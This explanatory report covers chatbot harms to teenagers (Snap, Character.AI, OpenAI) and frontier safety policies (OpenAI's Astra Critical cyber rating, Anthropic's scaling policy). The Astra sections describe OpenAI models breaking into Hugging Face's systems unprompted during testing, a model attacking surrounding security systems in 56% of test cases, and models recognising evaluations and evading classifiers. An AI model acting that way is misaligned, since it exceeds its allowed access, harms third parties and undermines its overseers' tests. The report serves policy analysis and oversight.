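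Snap had carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its chatbot, My AI, as UK law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had failed to adequately identify and assess the risks, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to withdraw My AI in the UK until it had completed an adequate assessment.

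Snap completed a new version of the assessment in November, with a fuller account of how My AI used personal data and a closer analysis of the risks to teenagers. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without ordering any change to the chatbot. It was satisfied that the assessment now complied with the law and that Snap had put appropriate safeguards in place.

Snap changed My AI less than it changed its assessment. In January 2024 it let parents stop My AI from replying to their children, but teenagers could still use the chatbot by default from the age of 13. The new control falls between steps 2 and 3 on the outcome scale because it blocks My AI only for teenagers whose parents act. The new assessment may have prompted the control, but Snap's chief executive was also due to testify to the US Senate about child safety that month, and the company had been adding parental tools for some time.

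The ICO prompted Snap to improve its assessment of My AI, but bad publicity probably prompted the first safeguards. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) starts from the use of personal data, so it is a poor way to find out whether a child is becoming too attached to a chatbot. For this reason, UNICEF Innocenti suggests using the D-CRIA Toolbox alongside it. The British outcome did not reassure other authorities. The US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department in January 2025, and Utah sued Snap in June, partly over the chatbot.

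### Character.AI closes its chats to teenagers

Character.AI users talk to characters that other users have created, including cartoon heroes and imitation therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had become deeply attached to one before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. The company denied liability. Suicide usually has several causes, and the lawsuits described here contain allegations rather than findings about why a young person died.

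Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, including a reminder after an hour of use. In December 2024, a few days after two Texas families filed another case, it announced a separate model for teenagers. Parents began to receive reports on how much time their children spent on the app, but not on what their children said. These were all step 2 measures, and teenagers could still use the app for its main activity, open-ended conversation with a character.

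On 29 October 2025 the company said that it would end such conversations for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and afterwards they could still make videos and stories with characters. This is step 3 on the scale, and a much bigger change than any Snap made. The company said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, based on the ages users had given, so it may have lost little revenue.

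Character.AI explained the change by citing news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even when content filters worked perfectly. Three more families had sued in September, one over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies that same month, California had passed a law on companion chatbots, and two senators had proposed a national ban for minors the day before the announcement. Outside pressure clearly caused the change, though no one complaint was solely responsible. The company did not cite any assessment that had recommended the change.

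A CRIA might have reached the same answer sooner. It would also have considered how teenagers who relied on a character would cope with losing it, and consulted some of them. The phased closure suggests the company saw the risk to these teenagers, although four weeks is a short time to find someone else to confide in.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits alone do not explain the filing.

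The sale raised a new child rights problem. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked the bankruptcy court to protect children in any sale. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists their concerns, which included chatbots that posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide things from their parents. Rijo found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the standard sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the officials wanted.

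Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its buyer on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Its chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding safety standards. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts and that state officials were still opposing it before a December court hearing. A good CRIA would cover such a sale, because the buyer inherits problems such as data collected without clear consent. It would also examine what stops a new owner from reopening the chats to teenagers. Character.AI closed them under its own policy, so the answer may depend on the sale terms and state law.

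### OpenAI after the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and came to confide in it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his dependence, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies it caused his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

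On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test of a single question and answer would miss this fault. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

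This is a reasonable compromise between protection and privacy, but it works only for families that set it up. A teenager can decline the link or remove it later, although the parent is told about a removal. OpenAI's second measure, age prediction, covers more teenagers. In January 2026 the company began using account details and patterns of use to estimate whether someone is under 18. It gives likely minors a more restricted version, and adults misjudged as minors can prove their age with a selfie. Both measures are mainly step 2, with some features closed to teenagers.

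The Raines' lawsuit is the most likely cause of the parental controls, or at least of their timing. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years without them, and OpenAI announced them within days of the complaint. The company said some of the work had begun earlier, which outsiders can't check. Meta, which the Raines had not sued, announced parental controls for its AI characters in October, so wider pressure on the industry must have mattered too.

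It is less clear that the lawsuit led OpenAI to introduce age prediction, because the company was also facing the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and California's new law. OpenAI had a commercial reason to tell adults from children too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that age checks would allow it to relax restrictions for adults.

The litigation continued after the changes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, including in its app's age ratings, and used children's data without proper consent. They also argue that flattery and imitated emotion build dependence, an argument states had used against social media companies. New private cases that month included one over the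 death of a 15-year-old, which the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced.

### What the safety tests covered

None of the frontier safety policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had in force in 2025 set a threshold for emotional dependence or self-harm. The death of one teenager does not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, or the lower threshold in its later framework for legal duties.

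The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included a related risk, persuasion, and the company tested whether GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, could shift people's political opinions. It removed the category in April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, but it concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a severe scale, so a lonely teenager's nightly conversations with a chatbot would not meet it.

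The companies did examine these dangers elsewhere. OpenAI warned in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, and called for further study. In March 2025 OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a four-week experiment with almost 1,000 adults. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, and the experiment included no children. But OpenAI had published a warning and some evidence before the Raines sued.

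OpenAI already tested its models for self-harm content before release, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave satisfactory answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. Anthropic began publishing similar tests in its system cards late that year.

A CRIA could use these measurements directly, but OpenAI published no score below which it would hold a model back. This matters because OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, who numbered about 800 million at the time, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations. That is about 1.2 million people a week. Multiplying that number by the 9% failure rate would not show how many bad answers the model gave, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, but the company could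 still set a limit for that rate.

### Who can object for a child

Children usually need an adult to bring a court case for them. Garcia and the Raines sued as bereaved parents, and a mother is acting with her two children in a proposed class action against OpenAI over data. UNICEF UK (2020) gives children's weaker access to complaints and remedies as one reason to assess their interests separately. Children may also not understand the harm until years later, so BSR recommends keeping remedies available as they grow up.

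Relying on parents fails the children who have the least support at home. A regulator can help some of them because it doesn't need a parent's permission to act. A teenager in the UK can complain to the ICO, but the ICO decides what to investigate, and its powers concern personal data. US state attorneys general have wider powers under consumer law and can afford long cases. But they also choose their own cases, and they generally act after a product has reached millions of children.

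New rules give families somewhat more protection. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. In Australia, industry codes that apply to companion chatbots from March 2026 require companies to keep sexual and self-harm content away from children. Neither set of rules gives children a say before a chatbot is released.

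Many European countries also have a children's ombudsperson or commissioner, an independent official who defends children's rights. Their network, ENOC, published a method for ombudspersons to conduct their own child rights impact assessments (CRIAs) after thirteen institutions had tried it on COVID-19 measures (ENOC, 2022). Its earlier guide, the *Common Framework of Reference* (2020), includes publication and later review among the stages of an assessment. An ombudsperson could in principle assess a chatbot whose maker had refused to do so, but would still need information from the company. Most ombudspersons can recommend changes but not order them.

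Most advice to designers, including the 5Rights Foundation's *Child Rights by Design*, recommends consulting children directly. It is much less certain that doing so changes products. Of the four public child rights impact assessments that BSR found, only the one for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, involved children directly, through interviews, focus groups and a survey. BSR describes the consultation but no resulting change to a product. Companies told BSR that they wanted to hear from children but did not know how to do so well across many countries. They also said that an assessment has more effect when the team behind it has power over decisions, which may matter more than how many children the team interviews.

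A company could easily collect better evidence by recording its design before teenagers see it, publishing their objections and listing what it changed. In October 2025, OpenAI instead appointed a council of eight experts on well-being, all of them adults, to advise it. OpenAI said that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

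## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold

Snap, Character.AI and OpenAI changed their chatbots for teenagers after bad publicity, deaths or lawsuits. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model the public had never used, because its own tests suggested that Astra might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI acted under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023.

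### How a test result becomes a decision

The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three dangers OpenAI tracks. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks that hackers already carry out. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat.

OpenAI needs safeguards before releasing a model rated High. If the model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release, because someone could misuse the model inside the company or the model could do damage by itself. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

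A decision goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model. They use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. They compare the scores with marks that OpenAI chose in advance. If the result is unclear, experts may carry out slower tests, such as laboratory studies.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
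4. Staff describe the safeguards they plan and how well these work. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board can reverse it.

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate the scoring. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six virologists got 22% right on average, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 31%, roughly the score a virologist needed to be in the top fifth. Astra got 56%. It passed three of the four tests for the High level, one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology. Answering questions about experiments is only an indirect measure of the ability to make a weapon, so the group has to weigh all the evidence, not just the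 scores.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in the process suggests. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. They can also accept weaker safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI must then disclose the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

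### Which dangers the companies cover

Anthropic and Google have similar policies, which they revise often. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in February 2026 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
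| Cyberattacks | Threshold | No formal threshold | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| A model that undermines human control | Under study | Threshold for sabotage | Under study |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Threshold |

OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties also lists manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no levels for it.

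None of the three policies has a threshold for emotional dependence, discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual images of real people or damage that builds up from many small harms. Astra's system card reports tests of how the model treats users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, but these results don't affect whether the model counts as High or Critical.

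In the first version of OpenAI's framework, a model was Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI later removed the persuasion category because persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and because it thought many of the solutions lay with society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI. His objection is a good one because OpenAI also keeps a list of dangers for further research, and a danger can go on that list without passing all the tests for a tracked category. Nuclear weapons are on it partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

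### Four weeks in August

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, gives the two conditions for the Critical level. A model needs to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
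- It can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began to monitor the model for risky actions wherever it could use tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI volunteered its plans to delay the release. The article adds that this may be the first time a leading AI company has agreed to slow one of its own models over cyber risks.

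On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold, and that it was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Most of the document dated from 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* pointed out, and models were now reaching levels its drafters had only imagined.

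On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. The evidence came from several kinds of test:

- Astra got a perfect score on a public test that asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, because Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. In one task it failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded with another that it remembered.
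- OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- Experts at OpenAI gave Astra a goal and then only supervised it. It broke through the defences of a widely used browser in 29 hours, although that copy lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version. A well-defended operating system took it less than 12 hours.
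- Irregular, an outside security company, set Astra 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest tasks.

The rating still required judgement, since the framework does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results as a reason to stay at High, but it chose the rating that meant more work and delay. One might expect a company that judges itself to do the opposite. But a Critical rating also has some benefit for OpenAI, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is extraordinarily capable.

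### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had made broadly available. The public version did not include the advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got those first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted security specialists through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

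The restriction makes a large practical difference. Security specialists often build a harmless demonstration of an attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks without the extra filters used in the released product, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches, which used more inside information, found some, but the company says it has taken measures against them.

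These safeguards also hinder people with good reasons to use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would stop some businesses and public agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The software may also interrupt work unrelated to security.

Astra reaches step 4 on the outcome scale because OpenAI held back parts of its development and its release. Blocking most users from the advanced cyber functions is step 3, and the filters and refusals are step 2. The release came 27 days after the first warning, but no one outside OpenAI can tell how long the delay was, because the company had not announced a release date.

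The evidence that the threshold caused these changes is better than in any of the chatbot cases. OpenAI published a dated finding, announced a decision that referred to it, and then changed its plans. But OpenAI might have restricted cyber functions anyway. In June Anthropic had released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, although its policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The US government was also working on a process for checking models before release, and had briefed some companies on it the same week as OpenAI's announcement. The threshold explains better than either of these why OpenAI stopped internal work on a model that outsiders could not yet use.

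### What the Hugging Face incident had already changed

Some of the slowdown began after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and had nothing to do with Astra's rating. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing those models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research systems from running code or using internet tools until it had secured each project. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of Astra's training.

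| What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Hugging Face incident |
| Isolated risky research work from the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Stopped Astra work that fell short of stricter rules | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Both |
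| Limited the cyber functions at release | Astra's Critical rating |

The order of events supports this division. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", so the decision to slow down came before the finding. OpenAI, however, cites both developments as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that the new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved.

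OpenAI would probably still have paused training for two weeks without the threshold. Even if the incident had not happened, it would have had to give Astra stronger safeguards, but it would have started work on them later and might have needed a longer delay.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the framework. OpenAI had been releasing models that it treated as High in cybersecurity since February, and the framework already called for protection against such models misbehaving during large-scale use inside the company. The break-in happened anyway, during the kind of testing the framework depends on.

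### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The April 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models in some detail but gives none for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. The company then paused the work that did not meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. This was consistent with the framework only if the new rules amounted to a Critical standard.

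During the same four weeks, OpenAI was therefore deciding what the standard should be and whether it had met that standard. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They released Astra without first publishing the revised framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published it since.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from 2025, anticipated this problem. It praised the new version for its clearer structure and for covering misbehaving models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards would work, and that the document was therefore not much of a commitment. The framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI used the same words when it declared Astra ready.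 That wording does not show whether the company accepted a one in a thousand chance of such harm or one in a million.

### The evidence on policies of this kind

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 policies would still have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would accept, named a level of capability at which it would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown dangers.

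These grades are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. OpenAI, for example, paused work on Astra under a policy from a poorly graded group. But an outsider would need the missing number for acceptable risk to judge the decision to release Astra.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found limited evidence of how well such policies work in practice. It also warned that tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become better at telling when they are being tested. Both warnings apply to Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. A few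 days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

### For and against thresholds

A company commits to a threshold before it knows what it will have to give up to keep it. In 2023 nobody at OpenAI knew which model would reach the Critical level or how much money would depend on that model. When the results arrived in August 2026, staff who wanted to slow down could point to a published rule instead of persuading their colleagues from scratch that cyberattacks mattered.

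Thresholds also give people something definite to argue about. Whether Astra broke through the browser's defences is a factual question, so Irregular could run its own tests and report a different result. Irregular could not have tested a promise to release models responsibly in the same way.

The strongest point in their favour is timing. A company can test a model months before anyone else has seen it and stop work the same day, whereas the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI could act only after a death.

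The main objection is that the company writes the rule and can rewrite it. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one company paused while its rivals carried on. OpenAI's clause on rivals reflects a similar worry. A rule that a company can relax when competitors ignore it is least reliable during a race, which is when people outside the company most need it.

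OpenAI also judges its own results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a dispute about who does this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Outsiders have no good way to check, which matters a great deal because the policy depends on the judgement of a few people. The board can overrule the chief executive, but it is also part of OpenAI.

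For Astra, the Critical threshold worked well in early August, when it gave OpenAI a reason to act on uncertain evidence. It was much less useful in early September, when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the model, because the framework contained so little detail about what would count as safe enough.

### People whose systems could be attacked

OpenAI planned its cyber safeguards around three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of power plants or other infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. A human rights impact assessment would have started from the people who depend on such systems, most of whom are not OpenAI's customers. These people might include a patient whose hospital cancels an operation because its records are locked, or a pensioner whose payment does not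 arrive.

An assessor would also have looked at attacks that are far too small for the framework to cover. Irregular reported that Astra found unknown flaws in mobile phones. Someone who breaks into one journalist's phone may learn the name of a source, who may then be imprisoned or killed. This harm is severe by the UN criteria but falls far short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards may well block the attempt. The harder case is a vetted customer, such as a government agency that uses Astra to defend its own network but might also want to read its critics' messages. OpenAI says it is taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk places. An assessor would ask how it identifies them, and whether dissidents and aid workers in those places lose a means of protecting themselves.

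The assessor might learn most from the people who have to repair the software flaws that Astra finds. OpenAI reports these flaws to the software's maintainers, which is good practice. But some widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, and a small hospital may take months to install a repair. OpenAI could have interviewed maintainers and hospitals before the release to learn how many reports they can handle and how much time they need. The assessor might then have advised OpenAI to open the advanced functions to hospitals and volunteer maintainers first, or to wait until repairs for the most dangerous flaws were installed.

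The tests also need an assessment, because a model can harm people before its release, as happened with Hugging Face. Axios reported that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. An HRIA can cover any business activity, so a company could use one before a dangerous test to work out who would be harmed if the model got out, whom it would have to warn and what it would owe them. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more strictly, which makes such an accident less likely but does not provide a remedy for any future victims.

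An HRIA would have had limits here. Interviews could not have replaced the technical tests, and consultation takes time. BSR spent two years on Meta's encryption plan, whereas OpenAI went from warning to release in 27 days. OpenAI could not have told hundreds of organisations about unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, though it could have asked them in general terms how they would cope with a sudden rise in attacks.

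The framework gave nobody outside OpenAI standing to object to the release. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate. The framework gives no such procedure to Hugging Face or to a hospital that fears an attack.

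## Anthropic's rewriting of its scaling policy

OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards for its Critical level when Astra reached it. Anthropic had tried to avoid this situation in 2023 by promising not to train or release a dangerous model until it had matching safeguards. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, as its models approached thresholds that required safeguards it doubted it could provide alone.

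### If-then rules

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not do so in time, it had to pause. ASL-3 dealt mainly with people of modest means and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

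Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had expected staff to build safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them, and rivals to adopt similar policies. It had also expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act. This mattered because the strictest safeguards would probably need government help.

In October 2024, after a year under the policy, Anthropic loosened some of its details. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also admitted that it had broken its own rules in small ways, such as finishing one round three days late, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

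### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but its tests could not rule this out, although they had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Claude Opus 4 as those who had only the internet.

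The main change to the product was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and could exempt vetted users whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct. Most other users would have noticed little difference.

The security measures protected the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are large files, this limit gives staff more time to notice a theft.

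These changes are step 2 on the outcome scale, and the policy very probably caused them. Anthropic had named the danger in advance and published a plan for the safeguards seven months before the release. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to get round the classifiers than to steal the weights, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This argument is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard in time.

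The classifiers also worked less well than Anthropic had believed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on one of the company's later reports, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that it had missed. The company then raised its risk rating.

### What version 3.0 took out

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic had voluntarily written a report on that risk for Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks after the 10 February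 statement, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing". It promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the new research threshold.

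| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model lacks adequate safeguards | Don't train or deploy it | Strongly consider pausing |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Same rule | Delay until there is a strong safety case or the lead is gone |
| All leading rivals have strong safeguards | Same rule | Delay until Anthropic's are as good |
| A rival goes ahead with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | No promise to delay |
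| Security against theft by powerful states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |

The old promise was weaker than it looked because it contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund traced through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 Anthropic could relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made this exception the starting point, so Anthropic now promises only the safeguards it can provide alone, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals do more too.

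Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, it added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to, which had always been true. An outsider could never show that a company had failed to "strongly consider" something.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic offered more information in place of the promise. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

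Much of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. This makes it easier to criticise than a general assurance of safety, because a reader can dispute one claim and accept the rest. Anthropic also admits that its models may recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. It raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", which a company would be unlikely to do if it were writing only for publicity.

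Risk Reports cover a much narrower range of harms than a human rights impact assessment. They focus on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defines as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. A Risk Report would therefore not cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot.

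The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments but promises to grade in public. One was to become better at finding ways round its own classifiers than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results over nearly five months. The goal was demanding and measurable, though Anthropic did the grading. Another goal required Anthropic only to launch some ambitious security projects, which it had done by April.

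### The research threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. Several of the revisions concern the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

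Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its methods 3 times as efficient, so that its effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, effective computing power would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' output might not be enough to achieve this, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

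Version 3.4, from July 2026, also excludes from the threshold any case where progress would have slowed without AI and AI merely keeps it steady. The exclusion makes sense because the company wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. But it also makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic introduced it when its models were already close to it.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still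 leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

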